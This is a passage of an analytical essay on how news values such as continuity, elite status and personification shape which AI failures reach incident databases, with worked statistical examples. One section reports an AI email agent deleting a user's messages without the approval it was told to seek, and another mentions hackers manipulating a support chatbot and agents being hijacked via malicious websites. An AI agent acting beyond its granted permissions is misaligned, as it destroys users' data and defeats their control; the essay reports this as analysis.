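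However, slow harms evidently do enter the collection. It includes 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use, which make up about 6% of the total and are the largest type of psychological harm, ahead of self-harm with 69. The study did not record how each incident came to light, so we don't know how many of the 79 emerged through lawsuits, regulators or investigative reporting. The claim that slow harms become public only when they culminate in a dated event therefore remains untested in the collection that seems best suited to testing it.

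### What happens after a key event

Frequency and unexpectedness are features of the failure itself, while continuity depends on what else is in the news, as it did for the demonstrations in Washington.

Kepplinger and Habermeier (1995), in *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality*, tested this by comparing coverage of AIDS, earthquakes and truck accidents before and after a key event in each field. A key event is one that gets exceptionally heavy coverage, such as a major earthquake in California. They chose what they called genuine events, which media coverage cannot cause, so if reports of earthquakes increase and earthquakes do not, the press must have changed its reporting.

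In *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*, Vasterman (2018) recounts Kepplinger and Habermeier's finding that the media reported similar events much more often after a key event than before it, although the number of events had not risen to match. The media also published more related material, such as statements from interest groups. Kepplinger and Habermeier write that journalists can create a false impression of a growing problem by returning to past events, giving new ones more coverage, and making both look very similar to the key event.

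A small example shows how continuity might work. Suppose there are 100 minor failures a month, and a newspaper covers those with a newsworthiness score of at least 6. Five qualify, and another ten score 5. If a key event adds one point to the score of every similar failure, the newspaper now covers 15, and readers may think that failures have tripled, although there are still 100 a month.

This suggests a way to distinguish continuity from a real increase. If failures of every kind had tripled, the mix of large and small ones in the news would stay about the same, whereas if journalists have lowered their threshold for coverage, the typical failure in the news should become less serious. According to Hellmeier and colleagues, Kepplinger and Habermeier found that smaller events received more attention although the frequency of events was constant. One could run the same check on the AIID by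 comparing the severity of similar incidents before and after a famous one.

Hellmeier and colleagues also estimated how large the effect is and how long it lasts. They counted the reports from three international news sources on each of 11,710 protests against authoritarian governments between 2003 and 2012, and treated the 510 protests with more than five reports as key events. After a key event, a protest in the same city within the next 21 days got about 34% more reports than it otherwise would have, adjusting for its size, violence and the number of other recent protests. A key event elsewhere in the same country had about the same effect, but one in a neighbouring country had none. A stricter analysis, which adjusted for conditions specific to each country in each year, reduced both estimates to around 20%.

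The effect had disappeared by the fourth to sixth week, and it was much weaker than the effect of a protest's size or of deaths among protesters. Continuity can help a story get covered, but it probably can't make an otherwise unremarkable event newsworthy.

Every protest in the study had at least one report, so the results concern how much attention a protest got, not whether it got any. Hellmeier and colleagues expect the effect to be larger for newspapers than for news agencies, which have more space.

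If AI coverage behaves similarly, continuity should distort a monthly count far more than an annual one. Four waves of three weeks would cover 12 weeks of the year, and a 34% increase in those weeks would raise the annual total by only about 8%. Barranco and Wisler, whom Hellmeier and colleagues also cite, found that the biases in Swiss newspapers' coverage of protests were remarkably stable over 30 years. This stability makes press reports more useful for following long-term trends. Mengesha and colleagues, for instance, compare one year with another because a constant bias largely cancels out. A comparison can still mislead if only one of the two periods contains a wave.

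### When coverage can change the events

Most AI failures are not genuine events in Kepplinger and Habermeier's sense. Other criminals may learn how to carry out a voice-cloning scam from a news story about one, and earlier victims may come forward because of it. In both cases, reports increase after the key event for reasons other than a change in journalists' standards.

The same difficulty arises with political violence. Brosius and Eps (1995), in *Prototyping through Key Events*, studied how German media selected news about attacks on foreigners after four notorious cases, at Hoyerswerda, Rostock, Mölln and Solingen. Police had recorded about 15,000 other attacks, which provided a baseline. According to Hellmeier and colleagues, the study found the usual excess of coverage after the key events. But attackers can read the news, so coverage might also have influenced the number of attacks.

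Vasterman considers it impossible to compare coverage with the number of cases for some subjects, because that number is not fixed. What people count as child abuse or random violence changes over time, often because of a key event, and victims and institutions become more willing to report it. The same problem applies to much of what the AI databases contain, since the definitions of a "deepfake scam" and an "AI-assisted" crime are at least as flexible.

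Kepplinger, who wrote the preface to Vasterman's book, accepts that researchers can run a proper test on only a few kinds of event, but does not think this matters much. He compares it to physicists verifying the law of gravitation in a vacuum, even though aeroplanes fly through air. The analogy is reasonable up to a point. Earthquakes show that news waves can occur without any change in the events, so such waves are a serious possibility for AI. However, the earthquake findings cannot show how much of a particular wave of AI stories arose without a change in events.

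Vasterman also describes Mark Fishman's 1978 study of a crime wave that existed mainly in the news. A television reporter combined three small stories, which would probably not have made the news separately, into one about rising crime against the elderly. Other reporters then looked for cases that fitted the theme, and each case they found made the theme look more important.

Something similar may have happened with deepfakes in 2026. The AIID stated in a blog post that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, *The Guardian* ran an article whose headline cited a "study" as finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. They think this gave a lot of authority to an informal blog post. The press was now drawing on a database that had itself drawn on press coverage, and journalists could present any later scam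 as part of an established theme. This doesn't mean that the underlying claim was false.

### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

Autonomous vehicle crashes are the nearest AI equivalent of earthquakes, because they have official records and a newspaper article is unlikely to cause one. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) between July 2014 and February 2025. They assigned each month to a phase using a rule based on the number of incidents and its recent trend. The number of incidents entered a phase of "rapid expansion" after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, and again after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. It returned to its earlier level within 6 to 12 months.

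This looks like continuity, but there are other possible explanations. Uber suspended all its autonomous driving after the 2018 death, and other companies became more cautious, so the later fall in incidents could reflect fewer autonomous cars on the road as much as fading interest. The initial rise is harder to explain that way. However, the database had no autonomous-vehicle incidents in 57% of months, so two or three extra entries could look like an expansion.

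The AIID's monthly counts correlated only weakly with the number of crashes officially reported in California. The correlation was 0.12, so the official count accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in the database. Allowing for late reporting raised the correlation to 0.20 at best, which was still not statistically significant. Some of the mismatch arises because the AIID's series also includes incidents outside California and Teslas with a human driver. Still, changes in the number of crashes seem to explain very little about when autonomous vehicles appear in the record.

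More driving could also explain any increase. Abraham and colleagues had mileage figures for December 2020 to November 2024, when the AIID's count of incidents was roughly flat. Incidents per million miles seemed to fall, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). It is weak additional evidence for Mengesha and colleagues' later finding that driving grew while crashes per mile declined.

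Deepfake incidents followed a different pattern. Abraham and colleagues found 296 of them in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025, with hardly any before 2023. They adjusted the counts for public interest, measured by Google searches for "deepfake", and for the availability of tools, measured by the popularity of eight software projects. After these adjustments, the increase began in March 2022 and had lasted for 43 months when the data ended.

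A real increase in deepfakes is the more natural explanation for this, especially as the technology has become much easier to use. A wave of attention that fades after a few weeks cannot explain it. The number of deepfakes can grow very quickly. After an update to xAI's chatbot Grok in late December 2025, TIME reports, users generated an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which comes to about 160,000 a day. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. Heavy coverage of sexualised deepfakes in the following weeks would have been a response to a huge number of actual images. The adjustment for use is crude, though, because the popularity of a software project is a poor measure of how many people use it to harm someone.

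### Shares of the news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the AIM's news reports on all subjects into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Some shares rose, some fell and some were intermittent.

Continuity best explains the intermittent pattern, in which a theme surges after a key event and then subsides. It does not explain well why a theme's share would rise for years, unless new key events keep occurring. Growing use of the technology is an obvious alternative explanation for such a rise.

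According to TIME, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation algorithms were among the systems most often involved in AI incidents before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake videos have outnumbered all three combined. The share of incidents involving autonomous vehicles has therefore fallen, but the number of crashes, and even the number of reports of them, may not have. If a database gains 20 vehicle incidents among 100 in one year and 30 among 400 in a later year, their share falls from 20% to 7.5% while their number rises by half.

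Something like this seems to have happened. The AIID's count of vehicle incidents was flat while deepfakes surged, and the crashes that US companies must report nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Fading novelty may also have contributed. A robotaxi crash was much stranger in 2018 than it is now, so if unexpectedness matters, each new crash should be less likely to become news. Testing this would require counting how many officially reported crashes got press coverage each year, adjusted for severity, because shares can't show it.

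Runs of similar incidents can also begin with a database's editors. In the roundup that the AI Incident Database published in August 2026, the editor describes how reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led to a search back through local coverage for earlier cases, which produced a large cluster of incidents from Kosovo. This closely resembles the first of Kepplinger and Habermeier's three mechanisms, in which journalists return to past events after a key event. The search made the record of Kosovo more complete, but the editor warns readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often such harms occur there. If a neighbouring country had just as many faked videos but no editor looked for them, it would appear to have almost none.

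## Elite companies, famous people and named individuals

The complaint that the AI record is full of "elite" failures can mean four things. The AI system may belong to a famous company, the victim may be famous, the event may involve a powerful country, or the story may be about a named individual of any rank. Galtung and Ruge (1965) had separate factors for elite nations, elite people and personification, and Galtung (2020) still kept them separate. Their list did not include famous companies. Counting these companies as elites extends the model beyond the 1965 evidence, though it is a natural extension because they are powerful and readers recognise them.

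Four cases from the AIID show how easily these features come apart.

| Incident | Famous AI company | Famous victim | Powerful country | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police in Maryland arrest Kimberlee Williams after a facial recognition match | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faked videos show Kosovo's former president Vjosa Osmani in compromising scenes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An attacker reportedly uses ChatGPT to plan a school stabbing in Finland | Yes | No | No | No |
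| A US strike, reportedly involving an AI targeting system, hits an Iranian primary school | No | No | Yes | No |

### Famous companies

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted who had deployed the AI systems in the 657 incidents that the AIID held in May 2024. Tesla had 39 incidents and Facebook 36, each about 6% of the total. Google had 28, Amazon 21, OpenAI 20 and the robotaxi company Cruise 12. Together these account for at most 156 incidents, or just under a quarter, which is a large share for six companies, though most incidents involved none of them.

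Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used a broader definition and found a higher figure. They listed 16 big technology companies and looked for them among the developers and deployers in 962 AIID incidents. At least one appeared in 35% of all incidents, and in 68% of those where the same organisation had built and deployed the system.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of 1,901 incidents. But the study compared incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so it could include only companies that file there. The 1,901 incidents came from a collection of 9,001, after the study excluded 6,771 that involved no such company and 329 that involved registered companies but lacked the filings needed for the comparison. The five companies' incidents, about 1,445, make up roughly 16% of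 the whole collection. Even if all 329 also belonged to these companies, their share would be only about 20%.

The sample also leaves out some famous names, such as OpenAI, which was not a registered company but had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Of the 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse, 1,706 have no company on record, so some of the unknown tools may come from famous firms.

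### Dividing incidents by users

Large companies may simply have more failures because they have more users. We can check this by dividing each company's incidents by its number of users. For illustration, suppose that Facebook had 3 billion users in early 2024 and OpenAI had 100 million. The incident counts come from Agarwal and Nene.

| | Facebook | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 36 | 20 |
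| Assumed users (millions) | 3,000 | 100 |
| Incidents per million users | 0.012 | 0.2 |

Facebook has nearly twice as many incidents as OpenAI, but OpenAI has about 17 times as many per user. Facebook had also been accumulating incidents for longer, so adjusting for years of use would widen the per-user gap. On these numbers, Facebook could rank high without any special interest from journalists.

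This doesn't show that the press ignored Facebook's fame, because the two companies' products can do different kinds of harm. The number of users is also a poor measure of exposure, since one person may use a product for hours a day and another once a month. A single entry can also cover many people. The AIID has one entry for Google's failure to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions of Android users in 2023, and one for reports that Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. Grouping victims like this makes large companies look safer per user than they are.

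The number of users doesn't explain every ranking, either. Cruise has about a third as many incidents as Tesla, which has sold millions of cars, but *Whose Risks Count?* puts Cruise's whole fleet at 950 vehicles when it recalled their software after an accident in October 2023. Novelty is one plausible reason, because a car with nobody at the wheel was a much stranger sight than a Tesla. Heavier use of the automation is another, because Cruise's cars drove themselves all the time.

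Isolating the effect of fame would require comparing two companies whose products fail in the same way at the same rate. Suppose two chatbots each give dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations. The famous one has a billion conversations and 1,000 failures, while the obscure one has 10 million conversations and 10 failures. If journalists pay no attention to fame, the famous chatbot should get 100 times as many stories. If it gets 300 times as many, fame might explain the remaining factor of three. Nobody has published such figures for chatbots. With only 10 failures, the obscure chatbot would probably get no stories, so it would look perfectly safe in an incident database.

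A company's fame may also help a case reach a journalist in the first place. Someone who gets bad advice from ChatGPT knows what to blame, but a rejected job applicant may never have heard of the company that made the screening software.

### Powerful countries and familiar ones

Agarwal and Nene found that 424 (47%) of the 905 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository in May 2024 concerned the United States alone. The United Kingdom had 59, China 53 and India 21. India has about 20 times as many people as the UK, so the UK has more than 50 times as many recorded incidents per person.

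These figures fit cultural proximity better than a preference for elite nations. China is far more powerful and populous than the UK but has fewer incidents in the repository. The UK presumably has more because its news is in English and easy for the repository's contributors to find. The United States is both powerful and familiar, so its large share is consistent with either explanation. It also has many of the AI companies and much of the AI use.

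Newsrooms in different countries also cover different AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the negative effects of AI described in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9% of Israeli articles and 15.5% of Indian ones. Coverage of privacy and security did not differ significantly between countries.

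Among American outlets, the differences by political leaning were about as large. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from outlets rated as right-biased and 24.9% of those from left-biased ones, but the two sides often covered different failures. Right-biased outlets covered Google's Gemini depicting the American founding fathers as people of colour, while left-biased outlets covered mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant Black woman after a facial recognition match. A failure can therefore be culturally close to one newsroom and distant from another in the same city. The right-biased outlets supplied fewer than 500 articles, so their percentages are less reliable.

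Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), found more agreement in its coverage of 27 countries. Societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation were the most common category in every region, appearing in 48.6% of articles from Asia, 52.2% from Europe and 55.6% from Africa. Both studies include only articles in English, which probably makes the world's newsrooms look more alike than they are. They also measure which risks journalists discuss, not which incidents they choose to cover. A better test of proximity would compare how the press in several countries covered the same failures, as Fetzer and Garg did with disasters.

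### Counting victims in 148 titles

Atherton's list of the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026 allows a rough test of whether elites dominate the record. The test requires a rule for who counts as famous.

- A victim is anyone the failure hurt or put at risk, or whom somebody targeted, imitated or falsely depicted using AI.
- A victim is famous if they hold or held public office, have a senior post, or already had a public profile. Everyone else is ordinary.
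- If a title reports a killing or an injury without describing the victims, they count as ordinary.
- Organisations are not victims for this purpose, and nor are lawyers and others who got into trouble through their own use of AI.

| Victims in the title | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people only | 51 | 34% |
| Famous people only | 29 | 20% |
| Both | 4 | 3% |
| Neither | 64 | 43% |

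Ordinary victims appear in 55 titles and famous ones in 33. Eleven of the 33 are public figures in Kosovo, whose local media the editor had deliberately searched. Without the Kosovo cases, the count is 55 to 22. Some classifications are debatable, such as treating the director of an Indian jewellery company as famous, but a second reader would have to move eleven titles from ordinary to famous to make the full counts equal.

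Famous companies do not dominate the list either. In 38 titles, the AI system belongs to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tesla or xAI. OpenAI has 13 of these and Alphabet 11, including seven Waymo cases. More than half of the titles (79 of 148) involve neither a famous victim nor one of these companies. Titles are an imperfect guide to whose system was involved, since a scam victim rarely knows whose software cloned a voice.

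Ten titles describe a scam aimed at a private person, couple or family. Five of them give a sum, and three of the sums are modest: about $2,000 for a resident of Indore in India, $13,000 for a man in Washington and $14,000 for a woman in Guelph, Ontario. The other two are £140,000 and nearly $1 million. Two more titles are about people in Florida who had lost a dog and received AI-generated pictures of it with a request to pay a vet. These cases are a small part of the list, but they show that a failure can enter the record without involving a celebrity, a large company or a large sum.

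Famous people are still heavily over-represented compared with their numbers. If one person in 10,000 is famous, a ratio of 33 to 55 is about 6,000 times what random selection from the population would produce. Part of this comes from the people who make fakes rather than from journalists. Nearly all of the 33 cases involve fake or AI-altered media about the famous person, and people who make fakes have their own reasons for choosing a face that everyone recognises. A deepfake of an unknown person, for example, would sell few investments. Fame therefore makes the harm itself more likely, much as a large number of users does for a company.

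In the four cases with both a famous and an ordinary victim, scammers used the famous person mainly to reach the ordinary one. They used the faces of the YouTuber MrBeast, the British financial journalist Martin Lewis, the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney and the crown prince of Dubai to try to get money from private individuals.

Richards and colleagues also found that most recorded harm affects people who are not famous. In their 962 incidents, the groups harmed most often were the public (39%), users of the system (35%) and vulnerable people (34%). Some incidents count in more than one group.

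A famous victim's name appears in 28 of the 33 relevant titles, but an ordinary victim's name appears in only 6 of 55. The rest use descriptions such as "a Washington man" or "female classmates". This fits Galtung and Ruge's suggestion that personification follows from the interest in elites. However, editors may leave out a private person's name to protect them, especially if the person is a child, so news articles about the same cases could be much more personal than the titles.

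### How bad it has to be for an ordinary person

Galtung and Ruge expected news about lower-ranked people to be both more negative and more unexpected. They reasoned that the press reports even the daily routine of elite people, but covers ordinary people only when something contrasts sharply with their normal lives, such as a sudden fortune or a crime.

The 148 titles fit the prediction about negativity. Of the 55 with ordinary victims, 17 mention a death, physical harm, a medical emergency or an attempt on someone's life. None of the 33 with famous victims reports any of these happening to the famous person. Another nine of the titles with ordinary victims concern sexual images, and two concern wrongful arrests.

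This pattern has another explanation. Almost everyone a robotaxi might hit is an ordinary person, so the victims of physical accidents would be ordinary even if editors ignored rank. Famous victims appear mostly because someone faked their image, which seldom injures anyone. The titles also include mild cases with ordinary victims, such as the graduates in Arizona whose names an AI system misread.

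Ordinary victims can get a lot of attention when the harm is serious and new, as happened after a case at a school in Westfield, New Jersey. In 2023, girls there learned that AI-generated fake nude images of them had circulated among other students. The police never recovered the images, but parents organised, one 14-year-old victim and her mother lobbied politicians in Washington, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Richards and colleagues treat the case as one of the most prominent examples in the AIID of a strong public response. By 2026 such cases were common enough that Atherton's list includes several similar school incidents.

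### One director's inbox

A fairer test of rank would compare a famous victim with an ordinary one of the same failure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) comes close to this. It concerns Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to sort her email.

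*OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, in Bangladesh's Daily Star, gives Yue's account. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, so she gave it access to her real one and told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. It started deleting emails without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Yue said the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction when it did.

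It isn't clear from the coverage how much damage this did. According to the database entry's title, the agent "tried to delete" emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds. Either way, the harm was minor by the AIID's standards.

Ordinary users seem to have suffered similar losses. Five days later, the OECD's monitor added an entry titled *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026). According to its summary, the agent had deleted users' emails and data from a hard drive, and a security flaw allowed malicious websites to take control of people's agents. The summary names no victims, and the entry combines the deletions with a flaw that could affect many more people. In the AIID's list of 148 titles, Yue's is the only OpenClaw case. Her entry also lists "OpenClaw users" and "email account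 holders" among those harmed, so ordinary users appear as a group within a director's incident.

This is what Galtung and Ruge would predict. Losing a few hundred emails was enough to make the news when they belonged to a Meta director, while the anonymous losses were reported alongside something worse. But the comparison is weak, because the second entry may partly describe Yue's own emails. The story also had attractions besides her rank. It was ironic, because she was an expert in preventing this kind of behaviour, and a finance director at Meta with the same problem might have got no coverage. She also published it herself, with a memorable comparison that journalists could put in a headline.

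The AIID created its entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event, and attached only one article to it. The single article is weak evidence of how much coverage there was. Richards and colleagues report that one frequent contributor stops looking for articles once new ones add nothing interesting, or when time runs out.

### When the AI system is the culprit

An AI agent has some of the features that, according to Galtung and Ruge, make individuals convenient for the news. It has a name, it acts quickly, and a journalist can make it the subject of a sentence, even though it is not a person.

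Coverage of Yue's case presented the AI system as the one acting. The Daily Star's headline described OpenClaw as going "rogue", and the OECD's AI-generated summary states that it "ignored her commands". In about a quarter of the 148 AIID titles, the subject is also an AI system that did something, such as the humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy in Xinjiang.

The choice of words affects who seems to be at fault. "Ignored" suggests disobedience, but on Yue's account the software had lost the instruction to seek approval. One could ask its developer, Peter Steinberger, why the design allowed a safety instruction to disappear, and ask Yue why she gave an experimental tool access to her real inbox. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* focused on Yue's decision, presenting the case as a warning to people who trust agents with too much access. The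 database entry lists Steinberger as a developer and Yue as both a deployer and a victim, which is less dramatic but more useful for working out responsibility.

Reports can also feature a famous product in place of the person who did the harm. Five consecutive titles in Atherton's list begin with "ChatGPT" and concern killings or attacks by people who had reportedly used it. Four of the five don't mention the attacker. A database of AI incidents has good reason to put the AI first, but a newspaper that did the same would give a chatbot the central role in a crime that a human committed.

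However, treating the system as the actor sometimes directs attention to the company behind it. Richards and colleagues note that people tend to blame the human operator when an automated vehicle crashes. But after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists asked why the company was allowed to offer a product it admitted was unfinished.

A company that is identified may still not accept responsibility. In the cases Richards and colleagues examined, a magazine publisher accused of using AI-generated authors blamed a supplier, and the maker of an inaccurate sepsis model pointed out that hospitals could adjust it. Incidents in which a single known organisation had built and deployed the system made up 45% of the AIID but only 33% of the incidents with a recorded response. This evidence is tentative because only 48 incidents had any response, and most responses came from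 people other than the developer or deployer. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, were over-represented among those with responses. Victims and their families had no company to hold responsible, so they turned to schools, the police and legislators. The resulting debate focused on punishing whoever made the images and largely overlooked the social media companies whose services let the makers stay anonymous.

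## How the factors combine

The deletion of Summer Yue's emails was a minor harm, but the story satisfied several news factors at once. According to the additivity hypothesis, such combinations make an event news. To test this, a researcher has to specify how much each factor counts and how to convert the total into a probability that the event becomes news.

### From a score to a probability

A general version of the model has two parts:

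score = (w1 × x1) + (w2 × x2) + … + (w12 × x12)

probability of publication = f(score)

Each x is 1 if the event satisfies that factor and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the factor's weight, and f is a function that never falls as the score rises.

Galtung and Ruge in effect set every weight to 1. Twelve yes-or-no factors can combine in 4,096 ways, but equal weights allow only 13 possible scores. Combinations with the same score should have the same chance of publication, including all 924 combinations of exactly six factors. If some of those 924 reached the news ten times as often as others, the equal-weight model would be wrong.

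Unequal weights are more realistic. For instance, the studies of protests and disasters suggest that an event's size should count for a lot. A model with adjustable weights is harder to refute, but it can still be wrong. Once the researcher has chosen a formula for f, twelve weights and a baseline have to account for 4,096 probabilities. A factor with a positive weight can also never reduce an event's chances in the model, so no set of weights could reproduce a pattern in which fame made severe failures more likely to become news but mild ones less likely.

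The shape of f matters too. Here are three possibilities with equal weights and invented numbers:

| Score | Floor of six | Each factor doubles the probability | Each factor triples the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.16% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 100% | 1.3% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 10% | 96% |
| 12 | 100% | 82% | 99.9% |

A floor is a score below which editors publish nothing. The odds are the probability of publication divided by the probability of no publication. All three versions are compatible with additivity, but they predict different patterns among published stories.

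### Five recorded failures and an imagined one

Five failures from the AIID show how the scoring works:

- **Indore scam.** A resident of Indore, India, sent about $2,000 to callers who used an apparently AI-generated voice resembling his brother-in-law's (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1566* (2026)).
- **Discord bans.** The chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts after its moderation system flagged harmless images such as spreadsheets and chessboards (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026)).
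- **South African grants.** People who receive social grants repeatedly failed an online face check. Officials had suspended 67,868 grants in one quarter, but it is unclear how many of these suspensions resulted from failed face checks (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1606* (2026)).
- **Instagram takeovers.** Hackers reportedly persuaded Meta's support chatbot to change the email addresses on prominent accounts, including the Obama White House's (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510*).
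- **Zoox near miss.** A robotaxi crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, without a collision (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1539* (2026)).

The sixth case is Mengesha and colleagues' hypothetical credit-scoring model, which penalises people from certain postcodes without anyone reporting it. It is scored on the assumption that it harmed at least 1,000 people in a country that is not a great power.

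Some factors depend on who is choosing the news, so the rules below are for an American news site. They are based on the facts of each case, not on how dramatically journalists described it.

| Factor | Satisfied if | Indore | Discord | Grants | Instagram | Zoox | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The events took a week or less | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold | Someone died or was badly hurt, or at least 1,000 people suffered a loss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
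| Unambiguity | The AI system's part is clear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meaningfulness | It happened in the US or involved a product widely used there | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Consonance | Readers would recognise the type of failure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unexpectedness | The immediate cause would still surprise them | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuity | A related dispute was already in the American news | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
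| Composition | It would balance the other stories that day | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Elite nations | A permanent member of the UN Security Council was central to it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Elite people | A victim was famous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Personification | A particular person acted or suffered harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negativity | Actual harm occurred | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
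| **Total** | | **4** | **8** | **3** | **9** | **5** | **3** |

Composition has no scores because it depends on what other stories an editor had that day. Consonance doesn't affect the ranking, since readers would probably recognise almost any AI failure as a familiar type. Meaningfulness and elite nations have identical scores, so with equal weights an American event gets two points for roughly the same thing.

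Several of the other scores are debatable. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bans affected about 0.004% of them. If threshold depended on the share of users affected, Discord would lose a point. The Indore case fails on unambiguity because the use of AI is uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Elderly Man Duped Of ₹1.83 Lakh By Fraudster Posing As Relative* (2025) describes what is apparently the same fraud, with the same sum and supposed brother-in-law in Australia, but doesn't mention AI.

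The ranking also depends on how much weight each factor gets. If threshold counted three times as much as any other factor, Discord would overtake the Instagram case by 10 to 9. The credit-scoring harm would rise from 3 to 5, level with the Zoox near miss and ahead of the Indore scam.

This exercise illustrates the model but does not test it. All five real cases became public and the sixth is fictional, so there is no real case that stayed out of the news to compare them with. The scorer also already knew which cases had made the news.

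But the exercise does show two problems that a real test would face. The first is that a failure's score depends on where the newsroom is. For an American newsroom, the South African case and the credit-scoring harm satisfy the same three factors, so the model gives them the same chance of publication. A South African newsroom would give the South African case at least one more point for meaningfulness, and two of the three reports in the AIID's file on it do come from a South African news site. The second problem is that the model scores every failure as if somebody had already noticed it. This probably matters more for these two cases, because grant recipients could see the face check fail, while the rejected borrowers had no way of knowing that their postcode had counted against them.

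The other problem is deciding which event to score. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, the Zoox robotaxi made its wide turn on 26 August 2025, and the company spent more than three months looking for similar behaviour in its own data. Both news reports in the AIID's file are about the December recall of 332 vehicles. Journalists may have been judging the newsworthiness of a recall by an Amazon company rather than that of the turn itself, in which nobody was hurt.

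### When a trade-off appears

Complementarity is the idea that news events low on one factor tend to be high on another. It follows from some versions of the model but not others. The difference is easiest to see with two yes-or-no factors.

The odds ratio measures how closely the two factors are linked. It is the odds of having the second factor among events with the first, divided by the same odds among events without the first. A value of 1 means there is no link, a value below 1 means a trade-off, and a value above 1 means that the factors tend to occur together. If n11 events have both factors, n10 only the first, n01 only the second and n00 neither, then:

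odds ratio among all events = (n11 × n00) / (n10 × n01)

Let p11, p10, p01 and p00 be the corresponding probabilities of publication. The number of published events with both factors is then n11 × p11 on average, and similarly for the other groups. Substituting these numbers gives:

odds ratio among published events = odds ratio among all events × (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01)

This formula is well known in epidemiology, where researchers often study only people who end up in a hospital or a survey. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) cites Berkson's examples of two diseases that are unrelated in the population but associated among hospital patients.

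Suppose there are 10,000 AI failures and two independent factors, each present in 30% of them. The table compares two ways journalists might respond.

| Factors present | All failures | Chance of publication (A) | Published (A) | Chance of publication (B) | Published (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4,900 | 2% | 98 | 2% | 98 |
| First only | 2,100 | 20% | 420 | 10% | 210 |
| Second only | 2,100 | 20% | 420 | 10% | 210 |
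| Both | 900 | 60% | 540 | 50% | 450 |

In case A, the second factor is present in 81% of published failures that lack the first (420 of 518), but in only 56% of those that have it (540 of 960). The odds ratio is (0.6 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.3. Published failures therefore show a clear trade-off between the factors, although the factors are independent among all failures and no editor has consciously tried to make up for one with the other.

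In case B, the second factor is present in 68% of published failures whether or not they have the first, so the odds ratio is 1. Journalists still strongly favour both factors, since 68% is far above the 30% in the full list of failures. So the lack of a trade-off is not evidence against additivity.

Complementarity appears when a second factor brings a smaller proportional gain in the chance of publication to events that already have the first. This happens in case A, where the second factor multiplies the chance by ten if the first is absent, but only by three if it is present. In case B, the second factor multiplies the chance by five either way.

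The trade-off therefore depends on the shape of f. If editors publish nothing that lacks both factors, p00 is zero and the trade-off is total, because every published event without one factor must have the other. If each factor multiplies the probability by a fixed amount, there is no trade-off. Jiang and Ding's results imply that selection lowers the odds ratio if both factors make publication more likely and either add fixed amounts to its probability or multiply its odds by fixed amounts.

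When the factors multiply the odds, the size of the effect depends on how common publication is. Suppose each factor again raises the chance from 2% to 20%. An event with both factors then has a 75% chance, and the odds ratio is 0.38. If each factor instead raises the chance from 0.02% to 0.1%, an event with both has a chance of about 0.5%, and the odds ratio is 0.997. So if every AI failure has only a tiny chance of becoming news, this version of the model predicts almost no complementarity.

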